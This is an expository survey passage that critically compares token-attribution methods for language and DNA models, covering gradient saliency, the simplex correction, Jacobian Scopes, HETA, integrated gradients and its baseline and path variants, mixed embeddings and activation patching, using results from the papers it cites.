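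Direct measurements of the error are scarce. The best indirect evidence comes from *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020), which searches for swaps that make a translation system fail. At each position, it takes the 50 swaps with the best estimates and runs the model on all of them to find the best one. Checking at least 10 was critical to strong results. This suggests the estimate is good enough for making a shortlist, but its top choice is often not the best swap.

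Pramanik and colleagues ranked tokens by gradient and compared this ranking with the effect of replacing the signals that flow from each token to the prediction. The rank correlation was 0.41 for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and 0.40 for Llama 3.1 70B. This is weaker evidence about swapping tokens, because the researchers changed internal signals rather than the tokens themselves.

Instead of relying on the gradient, one can replace a token and observe how the output changes. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) replaces each token with one of its nearest neighbours in an embedding space and compares several answers sampled from the model before and after the change. This method needs no gradient, and the altered prompt always consists of real tokens. However, it requires many runs of the model, and a word's nearest neighbour may not be close to it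 in meaning.

### A direction with no data

DNA models usually read each position as a one-hot vector of four numbers, one each for the bases A, C, G and T, which add up to 1. The vectors with no negative entries that add up to 1 form a simplex, in this case a tetrahedron with the four bases at its corners. Swapping one base for another moves along an edge of the tetrahedron, so no swap can depend on the part of the gradient perpendicular to the simplex. Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, point out that the data don't constrain what a network does off the simplex.

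A network's gradients can change without changing its prediction for any DNA sequence. Suppose we add the term c · (x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T − 1) to a trained network's output, where the four variables are the one-hot inputs at one position. The term is zero for every DNA sequence, so no prediction changes, however large c is. But all four derivatives at that position increase by c.

Majdandzic and colleagues remove this part of the gradient as follows:

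1. Leaving the simplex at a right angle means adding the same amount to all four numbers. The vector of length 1 in this direction is n = (½, ½, ½, ½).
2. The part of the gradient G that points in this direction is (G · n) n. Since G · n is half the sum of the four derivatives, every entry of this part is a quarter of the sum, which is their mean μ.
3. Subtracting this part leaves G − μ, so the correction is to subtract the mean from each derivative at that position.

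The gradient (3, 1, 1, −1) has a mean of 1, so the corrected gradient is (2, 0, 0, −2). The original gradient G is at an angle of about 35 degrees to the simplex, because the sine of that angle is (G · n) / ‖G‖ = 2 / √12 ≈ 0.577, where n is the unit normal to the simplex.

If the sequence has an A here, the estimated effect of changing it to C is 1 − 3 = −2 before the correction and 0 − 2 = −2 after it. The mean cancels in every such comparison, so anyone who only uses swap estimates never needs the correction. (Mutating every base in turn and running the network doesn't need it either, because the network then reads only real sequences.)

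The correction matters for maps that show the derivative for the base that is present. In this example, the A's score falls from 3 to 2. A position with the gradient (5, 5, 5, 5) outranked the A before the correction, but its score falls from 5 to 0, which is right because no swap there is expected to change the output. The corrected score is the average drop in output expected from replacing the base with A, C, G or T. For the A, the expected drops are 0, 2, 2 and 4, which average 2.

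Majdandzic and colleagues tested the correction on synthetic data, where they knew the right answer. They planted motifs, short patterns that particular proteins bind to, in 20,000 random sequences of 200 bases. Sequences in the positive class got 3 to 5 motifs from a pool of 10, and the others got theirs from a pool of 100 background motifs. The researchers trained convolutional networks of four designs to tell the classes apart, 50 times each from different random weights. The correction consistently brought the maps closer to the planted motifs, both for plain gradients and for three more elaborate gradient methods.

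They also measured how far the gradients pointed off the simplex. The last column of this table shows what a completely random direction in four dimensions would give:

| Angle to the simplex | Share of positions found | Random direction |
|---|---|---|
| More than 30° | about 20 to 40% | 39% |
| More than 45° | about 10 to 20% | 18% |
| More than 60° | about 5 to 15% | 6% |

Majdandzic and colleagues conclude that the networks' functions largely align with the simplex. That seems generous, since angles above 60 degrees were about as common as expected by chance, or more common. But many of the large angles occur at positions with low scores, so they do less practical damage than their size suggests. Networks that started with larger random weights had gradients that pointed further off the simplex.

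The synthetic experiment is stronger evidence than the tests on real DNA. For real DNA, the correct maps were unknown, so the researchers compared maps from single networks with the average map of 50 networks. They also chose some of their illustrations because the improvement was compelling.

The correction removes one source of noise, but Majdandzic and colleagues warn that it is no "magic bullet". It is also limited by the geometry, because real sequences occupy only the corners of the simplex and a path from A to C still crosses a point that is half A and half C. The correction doesn't change the slope along that path, even if that slope is wrong.

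The same argument does not apply to the embeddings of a language model. The differences between four bases span only three of the four dimensions, which leaves one direction that no swap uses. The 248,320 tokens of Qwen3.5-0.8B share a space of only 1,024 dimensions, and the differences between them will normally span all of it, leaving no unused direction to discard.

### Jacobian Scopes

Gradients are cheap enough to use on language models with long prompts, and Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, ask what output we should differentiate. A language model turns a prompt into a vector y at the last position, from which it calculates a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token. The Jacobian J of a prompt token is the table of derivatives of all the numbers in y with respect to all the numbers in that token's embedding. The token's score is the norm of vᵀJ, where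 v is the direction in y that we want to explain. There are three choices of v:

- **Semantic Scope** uses the direction that raises the logit of one chosen next token. This is plain gradient saliency for that logit.
- **Fisher Scope** uses the direction in which a small change to y most alters the probabilities of all next tokens taken together.
- **Temperature Scope** uses the direction of y itself. The length of y controls how sharply the probabilities concentrate on a few tokens, so this measures influence on the model's confidence.

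Each of the three scores takes one backward pass. In one example, Semantic Scope traced Llama 3.2's prediction that a person was "liberal" to the word "Columbia", and its prediction of "conservative" to "the South". All three scores are norms, so they don't show whether a token raised or lowered the quantity being explained.

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues tested the rankings on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, from the Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families. They had the models predict the last word of 1,000 stories and of 1,000 translations from German. For each method, they replaced the embeddings of the top-ranked 5, 10 and 20 percent of tokens with zeros and measured how far the log probability of the correct word fell. The best Scope significantly beat the better of two older methods, integrated gradients and gradient times input, in 10 of 12 comparisons. It lost one, and one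 was inconclusive.

The margins were mostly small. For the smallest Llama model on the stories, Fisher Scope scored 1.32 and gradient times input 1.28, while random tokens scored 0.26 (higher is better, with the minus signs left out). The comparison also favours the Scopes a little, because it takes the best of three Scopes and the best of two competitors from the same results. Surprisingly, Fisher and Temperature Scope often beat Semantic Scope, although they don't use the correct word. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues suggest that the most likely words in the prediction depend on the same tokens that change the whole prediction.

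The version of gradient times input in this experiment multiplies each derivative by its embedding number and takes the norm of the products instead of their sum. For "bad" this gives √(0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.72 instead of 0.2, and it no longer estimates the effect of setting the embedding to zero. So the results don't contradict the 2020 finding that gradient times input does well when the test zeroes embeddings, and they don't show that a norm beats the estimate designed for this test.

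The zeros themselves are a removal operator, and the models have normally never read them. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues therefore repeated everything with a padding token that the model could still attend to. For Llama and Qwen, the Scopes kept their places relative to the older methods. For the smaller Gemma model on the stories, the differences disappeared:

| Source of the ranking | Replaced with zeros | Replaced with padding |
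|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Gradient times input | 1.56 | 0.80 |
| Semantic Scope | 1.64 | 0.80 |
| Temperature Scope | 1.66 | 0.81 |
| Fisher Scope | 1.67 | 0.80 |

Integrated gradients looked less than half as good as Fisher Scope with zeros, but the two were equal with padding, where both were only a little better than chance. The rankings were the same in both cases, so the gap came only from the choice of operator. On the larger Gemma model's translations, integrated gradients beat Fisher Scope with zeros but lost to it with padding.

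Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues interpret the good scores as evidence that local sensitivity is a reliable proxy for a token's causal effect. For Llama and Qwen, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that tokens with large gradients matter far more than random ones. They didn't compare the Scopes with occlusion, so we can't tell how much less accurate the faster gradient method is.

### HETA and second derivatives

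If curvature causes the error, we could try to measure it. HETA, the method of Pramanik and colleagues, gives each token the score

score = M · (½ S + ½ I)

M is the token's share of the attention that flows through the layers to the prediction, weighted by the size of the vectors it passes on. S measures the curvature of the next token's log probability, using second derivatives. I is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions with and without the token. None of the three can be negative, so HETA doesn't show whether a token makes the prediction more or less likely either.

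HETA has to remove tokens to compute I, and Pramanik and colleagues allow replacing them with a zero vector, an average embedding or a special stand-in. This brings back the choice of replacement that a pure gradient avoids. HETA also uses no first derivative, so if a token's effect were perfectly linear, S would be zero and only the masking term I would reflect the effect.

Pramanik and colleagues want S to capture interactions between tokens, but their formula for estimating it uses only the Hessian blocks that pair a token with itself. The Hessian has a block of second derivatives for each pair of tokens, and the interaction between "not" and "bad" belongs in the block for that pair. For "bad", the formula measures how the slope changes as the embedding of "bad" moves, but not how it changes as the embedding of "not" moves.

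On prompts that test links between distant words, HETA scored 10.3 with GPT-J on soft comprehensiveness, the measure Zhao and Shan used for ReAGent. The best of nine competitors scored 2.05, and integrated gradients scored 1.87. On an ordinary deletion test with the same model and prompts, HETA scored 0.60, GiLOT, another method for text generators, scored 0.59, and integrated gradients scored 0.52. HETA's lead shrank from fivefold to almost nothing when the test changed, which suggests that much of its advantage comes from the test.

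For a third test, Pramanik and colleagues built 2,000 paragraphs that each join an irrelevant piece of a story to a science passage containing the answer to a question. The measure is the share of the total score that falls on the relevant tokens minus the share on the story. This difference can't exceed 1, but the reported values are 4.80 for HETA and 3.60 for ReAGent with GPT-J. Either the definition or the numbers must be wrong, so this test can't support the ranking.

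The experiments that remove one part of HETA at a time are more informative. In one, Pramanik and colleagues copied internal vectors from a text with the relevant evidence into a similar text without it, and checked whether any of the five top-scoring tokens came from the evidence. Averaged over four models, at least one did 86 percent of the time with the full method, 77 percent without the curvature term, 73 percent without the masking term and 70 percent without the attention term. Curvature seems to help, but less than the other two terms. Full HETA took 455 seconds for 1,000 texts of 512 tokens. Replacing the second derivatives with squared gradients reduced this to 240 seconds and lowered the deletion score from 0.61 to 0.52.

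## Does integrated gradients depend on inputs that cannot occur?

A gradient gives the slope at the original text, but the slope may change before we reach another token. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) addresses this by averaging gradients along a path from a baseline to the text. Unlike plain gradients, this method, called integrated gradients, guarantees that the scores add up to the change in output between the baseline and the text. But almost every point on the path consists of vectors that no text produces, and we can prove that the scores depend on the model's behavior at those points.

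### The path and the sum

Let x be the list of all the numbers in the text's embeddings, and x′ the same list for the baseline. The path is the straight line x′ + α(x − x′), where α runs from 0 to 1. The score of the i-th number is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ dα

with the derivative taken at each point of the path. A token's score is the sum over the numbers in its embedding.

In practice, the software approximates the integral with a sum. It computes the gradient at m evenly spaced points on the line, averages the results and multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5 percent of the right total, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system.

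Averaging gradients along the path can capture a change in output that the gradient at the input misses. Suppose a model's output equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though the output is 1 higher than at the baseline x′ = 0. Along the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1.

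The guarantee is called completeness, and its proof is short. By the chain rule, the output changes along the path at the rate

df/dα = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives f(x) − f(x′) on the left and the sum of the scores on the right. If the computed scores don't add up to this difference, the sum used to approximate the integral needs more points.

### Same outputs, different scores

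Let s be 0 when one token is absent and 1 when it is present, and define t the same way for a second token. The functions st and s²t agree on all four possible inputs, since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. Along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both variables equal α.

| | st | s²t |
|---|---|---|
| Output with both tokens | 1 | 1 |
| Output with one token or none | 0 | 0 |
| Derivative for s on the path | α | 2α² |
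| Derivative for t on the path | α | α² |
| Integrated gradients | ½ and ½ | ⅔ and ⅓ |
| Shapley values | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

Shapley values use only the four outputs where s and t are each 0 or 1, so they are the same for any two functions that agree on those outputs. Under s²t, integrated gradients gives the first token twice as much credit as the second, only because it also uses values between 0 and 1, which no text can produce.

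The credit can be split between the two tokens in any way that keeps the total at 1. The term c · s(1 − s)t is zero on all four inputs, but adding it to st moves c/6 of the credit from the first token to the second. With c = 6, the scores become −½ and 1½. Completeness still holds because it constrains only the total.

The same effect can flip the sign of a word's score in "not bad". With [MASK] as the stand-in, the function 0.60 − 0.40t + 0.70st reproduces the invented classifier's four outputs, where s stands for "not" and t for "bad". Integrated gradients gives "not" 0.35 and "bad" −0.05, the same as the Shapley values. If we replace st with st², the four outputs stay the same, but the scores become 0.23 and 0.07, so "bad" now supports the positive verdict.

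Whether this violates implementation invariance, one of the method's own axioms, depends on what counts as the model's domain. The axiom requires equal scores for networks that compute the same function, which Sundararajan and colleagues define as having equal outputs for all inputs. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) defines it as dependence only on the mapping from the model's domain to its range. If the domain includes every vector, st and s²t are different functions and the axiom holds, but if it includes only texts, they are the same function and the axiom fails.

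I expect most readers of a language model's heat map to have texts in mind, but the wider domain is a natural choice in the field the formula comes from.

That field is economics, where the function gives the cost of a project and the inputs are the amounts that different participants want. A participant can ask for half as much, and that request has a real cost, but a text cannot contain half a token.

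The proof shows that the scores can be arbitrary. Whether they are arbitrary for trained networks depends on how those networks behave at points between token embeddings.

### The choice of baseline

The baseline is one end of the path, so it affects both the total and how the tokens share it. Four choices are common:

| Baseline | Representable? | Familiar to the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | normally not | no |
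| Mean of all embeddings | normally not | no |
| [PAD] at every position | if the vocabulary has it | hardly, because the attention mask normally hides padding |
| [MASK] at every position | if the vocabulary has it | BERT met scattered masks, not whole texts of them |

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the zero vector as the baseline for text, though they acknowledge that it isn't a valid input. They choose it because training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so the zero vector is the extreme case of an unimportant word. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, prefers [MASK] because an untrained [PAD] vector could lie close to a meaningful word.

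Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, ran the clearest test, because they knew which tokens mattered. They inserted made-up tokens into some of the training texts and let those tokens determine the label. The resulting BERT models were almost perfect on new texts with the inserted tokens, while models without this training could only guess. A faithful method should therefore rank the inserted token first. The table shows how often it did when there was one such token, in film reviews (SST-2 and the longer IMDB) and in Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity:

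| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, zero vector | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Integrated gradients, [PAD] | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Integrated gradients, [MASK] | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Norm of the plain gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

With the zero vector, integrated gradients matched gradient times input to two decimals on all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, so hundreds of extra gradients brought no benefit. The norm of a single gradient did far better. (For an older type of network, the LSTM, integrated gradients found the single token nearly every time, so the failure is not general.)

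Enguehard also found a large effect on SST-2, where changing the baseline token from [PAD] to [MASK] raised the comprehensiveness of integrated gradients from 0.251 to 0.445 for DistilBERT and from 0.235 to 0.345 for BERT. The log-odds scores in the same experiments are harder to compare because the test apparently switched tokens too. The log-odds score of gradient times input for BERT changed from −0.454 to −0.263, even though that method uses no baseline.

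Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, using a RoBERTa model that rates how goal-directed a text is. The choice of baseline made little difference, but [MASK] was consistently the worst of the four, and they chose the zero vector. Part of the reason may be that ordinary fine-tuning can spoil a model's handling of [MASK], as Madsen and colleagues found. That can't be the whole reason, because Enguehard's RoBERTa models did better with [MASK]. This evidence doesn't support recommending one baseline for all models.

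### Close to the zero vector

For current language models, the best evidence about the path comes from Liu and colleagues, who introduced the Jacobian Scopes. They plotted the gradients for Llama 3.2 at several points between the zero vector and a prompt. At α ≈ 0.01, where the embeddings have a hundredth of their normal length, nearly all of the gradient fell on the first few tokens. They attribute this to attention sinks, the tendency of transformers to attend heavily to the earliest positions whatever they contain. The gradients at this point were also large, so they dominated the integral. Halfway along the path, words like "and" often had the highest values. The final scores obscured "Columbia", although a plain gradient traced the prediction "liberal" to that word.

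The distortion near zero is real, but it doesn't ruin integrated gradients' ranking of tokens for every model. Liu and colleagues conclude that the method performs poorly for language models, but their benchmark results vary by model. Integrated gradients beat the plain gradient of the same target word on both Qwen2.5 models and lost to it on both Llama models. This held on both datasets, whether the test replaced tokens with zeros or with padding. They also take the norm of each token's scores instead of the sum, which gives up completeness. In *GrAInS* (2025), a paper on steering language and vision-language models, integrated gradients was the most reliable of the gradient methods compared.

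### Moving the path towards real words

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, tried to repair the path by bending it towards real tokens. For each word, their algorithm works from the word back to the baseline:

1. Look up the word's nearest neighbours in the embedding table.
2. Choose one as an anchor. The "greedy" version picks the neighbour that step 3 will move the least.
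3. Keep those of the anchor's numbers that lie between the word's and the baseline's. Replace each of the others with the word's own number, moved 1/m of the way to the baseline.
4. Make the result the next point on the path, and repeat from the anchor until there are m points.
5. Multiply the gradient at each point by the step to the next point, and add up the products.

As in the previous section, "bad" is at (2, 1). The baseline is (0, 0), m = 10, and the anchor is "good" at (1, 3). The anchor's first coordinate, 1, lies between 0 and 2, so it stays the same. Its second coordinate, 3, doesn't lie between 0 and 1, so it becomes 0.9. The path therefore goes through (1, 0.9), which is not "good" and probably not any other word.

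Sanyal and Ren measure the word-approximation error, which is the average distance from each path point to the nearest real embedding. On SST-2, this error fell from 0.344 to 0.227 for DistilBERT, from 0.669 to 0.439 for RoBERTa and from 0.302 to 0.173 for BERT. It would be zero without step 3, which they include because they believe the sum is valid only if every embedding coordinate moves in one direction. Enguehard points out that path integrals don't require this.

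They tested the method on these three models and three sets of film reviews: SST-2, IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes. By their count, it beat ordinary integrated gradients in eight of the nine combinations. However, most of the gain remained when they drew the anchors at random from the whole vocabulary, so it matters little which real words the path approaches. On IMDB, the log-odds score (lower is better) was −0.446 for the straight path, −0.834 for random anchors and −0.878 for the best version.

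The bent path also weakens completeness. Going from 10 to 300 points cut the error in the total from 8.1 to 0.7 percent with ordinary integrated gradients, but raised it from 2.3 to 11.0 percent with the discretized version. The error grew because the extra points make the discretized path longer instead of filling it in. Adding midpoints between neighbouring points reduces the error, but it brings back the kind of vector the method was meant to avoid.

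*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) controls the path more tightly. It places evenly spaced points on the straight line, looks for a real word near each one, and then applies step 3. It also changes the baseline from [PAD] to [MASK]. On film reviews and the question-answering dataset SQuAD, the median error in the total was 15 to 31 percent, compared with 30 to 110 percent for the earlier method. This is still well above the 5 percent limit that Sanyal and Ren set. On SQuAD, comprehensiveness for the start of the answer was 0.742, compared with 0.732 for the straight path and 0.724 for the earlier method.

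### One word at a time

Enguehard objects that moving all the words at once can change the meaning of the sentence. Sequential integrated gradients instead gives each word its own straight path, from [MASK] to the word, and leaves the rest of the sentence as it is. Completeness then holds for each word separately:

score of word i = f(x) − f(x with [MASK] in place of word i)

The right-hand side is the occlusion score with [MASK]. Sequential integrated gradients then divides all the scores by a common factor, which doesn't affect their ranking. So with enough points on the path, it ranks words exactly as occlusion does. Occlusion needs only one extra run of the model per word, but Enguehard doesn't compare the two methods.

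This solves the problem of the two functions. With t fixed at 1, the derivative for s is 1 under st and 2α under s²t, and both integrate to 1. The second token also scores 1 under both. The gradients still come from vectors that match no token, but they always add up to the difference in output between two representable inputs.

One drawback, as usual with occlusion, is that the scores need not add up to the change in output between the fully masked text and the real one. For BERT on SST-2, the average gap between the sum of the scores and that change was 4.82, compared with 0.304 for ordinary integrated gradients. The method is also slow, taking about five days on 2,000 IMDB reviews with BERT. Aghababaei and colleagues found it about ten times slower than the ordinary method and better only in comprehensiveness on texts of up to 10 tokens.

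### Path or baseline?

The three repairs come from separate papers that share models and datasets, so we can compare their results. This table gives comprehensiveness on SST-2 (higher is better). The first two rows come from Sanyal and Ren, the uniform variant from Sinha Roy and Kundu, and the rest from Enguehard.

| Method | Baseline | DistilBERT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight path | [PAD] | 0.248 | 0.237 |
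| Discretized, greedy | [PAD] | 0.310 | 0.292 |
| Uniform discretized | [MASK] | 0.389 | 0.293 |
| Discretized, greedy | [MASK] | 0.384 | 0.287 |
| Straight path | [MASK] | 0.445 | 0.345 |
| Sequential | [MASK] | 0.473 | 0.392 |

With [MASK] as the baseline, the straight path outperforms both discretized methods. Enguehard found the same against the original discretized version for all nine combinations of model and dataset. Sinha Roy and Kundu used [MASK] for their own method, but the straight path they compared it with has SST-2 scores identical to the earlier [PAD] results, so much of their reported gain probably comes from the change of baseline. The discretized paths pass closer to words but don't remove the gaps between tokens, so Enguehard goes too far in taking the straight path's better results as evidence that those gaps matter little.

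The discretized methods choose the path for each position separately, so the words near a point on the path may not form a sensible sentence or keep the meaning of the input. For the review "not bad", a point might lie near "never" in the first position and "good" in the second, which together mean the opposite of the review. Sanyal and Ren acknowledge that they don't strongly enforce the meaning of the whole sentence. Even at a point that exactly matches a sensible sentence, the gradient describes the effect of moving to vectors that match no token.

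A path can avoid these problems by replacing one token at a time and recording the actual change in output. The changes add up exactly to the total difference in output, and every input along the way is a sequence of actual tokens. But the scores depend on the order of replacement. If the output is st or s²t, the token replaced second gets all the credit. Averaging over all orders gives the Shapley values, which require many model runs on texts with gaps. In genetics, *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) leads the path through the genetic profiles of real people, so the inputs at those points are complete profiles that actually occur. An equivalent for text would need a chain of real reviews between the baseline and the review being explained.

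Research on images has separated the effect of the path from that of the baseline more carefully. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, prove that bending a path between fixed ends can't change the total attribution and only moves credit between features that interact. They also tested curved paths from image generators, which are meant to stay close to realistic pictures. Straightening these paths without moving the ends left the explanations as good or better. Averaging over straight paths from several random-noise baselines worked best, ranking first among 15 methods on seven of nine measures. A half-noisy picture is probably easier for a model to handle than a half-length embedding, so the result may not carry over to text, but the comparisons with [MASK] point in the same direction.

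## How do models respond to embeddings that match no token?

A point halfway along the path of integrated gradients matches no token, and neither does an embedding with added noise. Such inputs are not representable, but a neural network can still process them because it accepts any list of numbers of the right length. It might treat a vector between two words as something in between, or it might produce nonsense. We can only find out by testing the model.

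### Half an apple

Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, tested this on six open models from 2023 and 2024, from the Llama, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families. In one experiment, they kept the embeddings unchanged but made the tokens "shorter". They asked the models how many fruits the sentence "apple apple apple apple" mentions. Each token normally takes up one position, but they gave each "apple" a duration between 0.1 and 1, which reduced its share of the attention and moved the later tokens closer, to fractional positions. With a duration of 0.5, four apples take up two positions, an input that no text produces.

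With full-length tokens, every model answered 4. As the apples got shorter, the top answer of Llama 3 8B moved from 4 down to 1, and the probabilities changed gradually in between. On 200 similar sentences, the researchers counted how many different answers came top at some duration, and divided by the number of repeated words. A model that ignored duration would score 0.26. The average was 0.74, with 0.47 for Mistral and 0.92 for Llama 2. (The measure only looks at number tokens, so it can't reveal whether a model sometimes preferred a meaningless word.)

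Marro and colleagues conclude that the models have a notion of half a token. A simpler explanation is that the models' counts depend partly on how much space the words take up, so squeezing the words lowers the count. A test with sums fits this explanation. When the researchers shortened the "13" in "The sum of 24 and 13 is", Llama 2's answer changed as if it were adding a single-digit number. Across many sums, five of the models did this cleanly in 77 to 90 percent of cases. Llama 3 did so in only 26 percent, but it encodes a two-digit number as one token, which leaves no second position to squeeze.

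### Between apples and bananas

Another experiment does change the embedding. It fills a gap in the prompt with the vector

(1 − α) · e(apples) + α · e(bananas)

where α runs from 0 to 1. When the prompt asked whether these things are red, Llama 3's answer moved smoothly from yes to no. When it asked whether they are a fruit, the answer was yes all the way. Asked to repeat the word, the models produced only tokens related to apples or bananas.

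When asked for the most common colour, Llama 3, Gemma 1 and Mistral answered "green" for some of the vectors near the midpoint between apple and banana. Marro and colleagues take this as evidence that the models represent an intermediate fruit that is neither red nor yellow. But green is a reasonable second answer for apples and for unripe bananas, so it may come first only because "red" has become less likely and "yellow" is not yet likely enough to replace it.

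The larger test used 50 pairs of objects and four yes-or-no questions per pair, such as whether apples can be eaten raw. In 21 percent of the usable cases, at least one mixture of the two objects gave a probability of "yes" or "no" that was at least 0.05 outside the range between the values for the unmixed objects. The share was 32 percent for Llama 3 and 10 percent for Gemma 2. So the models usually treated a mixture as something in between, but this doesn't explain a sizeable minority of cases.

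The output also changed unevenly along the path. Marro and colleagues divided its steepest slope by its total range. This ratio would be 1 for a straight line, and it averaged 6.2 across the models, so at its steepest rate the output would cover its whole range in about a sixth of the path. If the steepest change comes in the middle, the gradient at "apples" can be close to zero even though replacing it with "bananas" would reverse the answer.

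### Mixtures as working inputs

Some recent methods deliberately feed mixed embeddings to language models. A model normally picks one next token and then reads that token's embedding. In *Soft Thinking* (2025), while working through a problem, the model instead reads the average of the candidate tokens' embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. The paper reports higher accuracy with fewer tokens and no retraining, which suggests that models can process at least some mixtures.

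The gains may be weak evidence of how models handle true mixtures, though. According to *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (2026), work from 2025 found that models using this method rely mostly on the most probable token. When one token has a probability of 0.95, the mixture is close to that token's embedding anyway. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) states that some mixtures are harder for models to interpret, particularly those spread over many tokens.

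Researchers disagree about whether mixtures of token embeddings are out-of-distribution. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) argues that a weighted sum of embeddings stays within the model's input space, which reduces the problem. *Soft Thinking* describes its own inputs as out-of-distribution because the models were trained only on single tokens, and warns that long chains of these inputs can make the output collapse. *CoTS* (2026) also reports drift and repetitive text, and tries to prevent them by mixing the embedding of one sampled token back in. *Soft Thinking* seems right about training, but collapse is weaker evidence against attribution methods. They usually need only the next output, so errors don't build up over a long chain.

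Small departures from a familiar token's embedding seem safer than large ones. Diffusion language models start from a sequence of [MASK] tokens and replace them with words over several rounds. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) moves the embedding of [MASK] part of the way towards those of the likely words. On programming problems, all four models were most accurate when the embedding moved 30 percent of the way, and less accurate when it moved further. The paper suggests that a vector too far from [MASK] no longer marks the position as open.

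Mixtures of token embeddings may cause trouble partly because they are too short. In *Lost in Interpolation*, Nigam, Bansal and colleagues (2026) found that the token embeddings of a small diffusion model all have about the same length, so they lie near the surface of a sphere. A straight line between two of them passes through the inside of the sphere, where vectors are shorter. The angle between the embedding of [MASK] and the average embedding of the likely words was about 73 degrees. At that angle, the midpoint between two vectors of equal length is 20 percent shorter than either. Nigam and colleagues also tried mixing along a curved path on the surface, and trained the model further with each kind of mixture. With 64 rounds of filling in, the generated text had a perplexity of 72.5 with curved mixing, 82.6 with straight mixing and 87.3 with none. Perplexity measures how unpredictable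 the text is to another model, and lower is better.

The lost length probably doesn't explain this difference. During training, the model learned to move only about 3 percent of the way with straight mixing, which shortens the vector by 2 or 3 percent. With curved mixing, it moved nearly twice as far, so it also received more information about the likely words.

### What surrounds a token

If models handle small departures well, we might hope that a small step from a token always means a small change. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, give a reason for doubt. The manifold hypothesis holds that data lie on or near a smooth surface, possibly with many dimensions, that looks flat from close up. They tested it for the token embeddings of four models as follows:

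1. Pick a token and count how many other tokens lie within a distance r of it.
2. Increase r and plot the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r. On a smooth surface with d dimensions the count grows roughly as rᵈ, so the plot is a straight line with slope d.
3. If the slope changes significantly, reject the hypothesis for that token.
4. If the slope increases with distance, also reject a looser hypothesis, which lets the surface have extra dimensions at short range.

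For the "#" token in GPT-2, the slope is about 53, and the test found nothing irregular. Even for this token, a 10 percent larger distance includes about 150 times as many tokens.

The test rejected the manifold hypothesis for about one token in a thousand: 68 of 50,257 in GPT-2, 54 of 50,254 in Pythia 6.9B, 40 of 32,016 in Mistral 7B and 33 of 32,016 in Llemma 7B. The threshold was p < 0.001, which would flag about as many by chance without a correction for the number of tests. Robinson and colleagues say that their p-values include this correction. The smallest p-values, from 3 × 10⁻⁷ down to 5 × 10⁻⁹, are also too low for chance to be a likely explanation. Many of the tokens that failed the test are word fragments or can only begin a word.

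Robinson and colleagues expect prompts with irregular tokens to produce less stable responses, but they didn't measure any responses. They examined only the tokens' positions, and a network can be smooth around an irregularly placed token. They also acknowledge that a strongly curved surface could lead to the same rejections.

Distance in embedding space is a poor measure of how much a word has changed. One token may have hundreds of others within a given distance, while another has none. A method that adds the same amount of noise to every token's embedding therefore doesn't treat tokens equally, even if the model responds smoothly everywhere.

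### Noise or a real word?

The most direct comparison between invalid embeddings and real tokens comes from activation patching, a technique for finding which parts of a model produce an answer. It needs three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its internal values.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, for which it no longer answers "Paris".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but put the saved values back into one component. If "Paris" becomes likely again, that component matters.

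Researchers commonly corrupt the prompt either by adding random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of "Eiffel Tower" or by swapping in a similar name, such as "Colosseum". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two methods on GPT-2 models and found that the choice changes the conclusions.

For factual recall, they restored groups of neighbouring layers in GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of prompts. With noise, the effect of restoring layers peaked clearly in the middle layers, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign that the model retrieves facts there. With swapped names, the peak was hardly visible. Across group sizes, the peak was 2 to 5 times higher with noise than with swapped names.

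In a second task, the model has to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier research had identified the attention heads, small units that each move information between positions, that GPT-2 small uses for this. Zhang and Nanda looked for 13 of them. Using the probability of the right name as their measure, they found 6 with noise and 6 with swapping, but the two sets differed. They found none of the three "name movers", which copy the answer to the end of the sentence, with noise, and one with swapping. Of the two heads that detect a repeated name, they found one with noise and neither with swapping.

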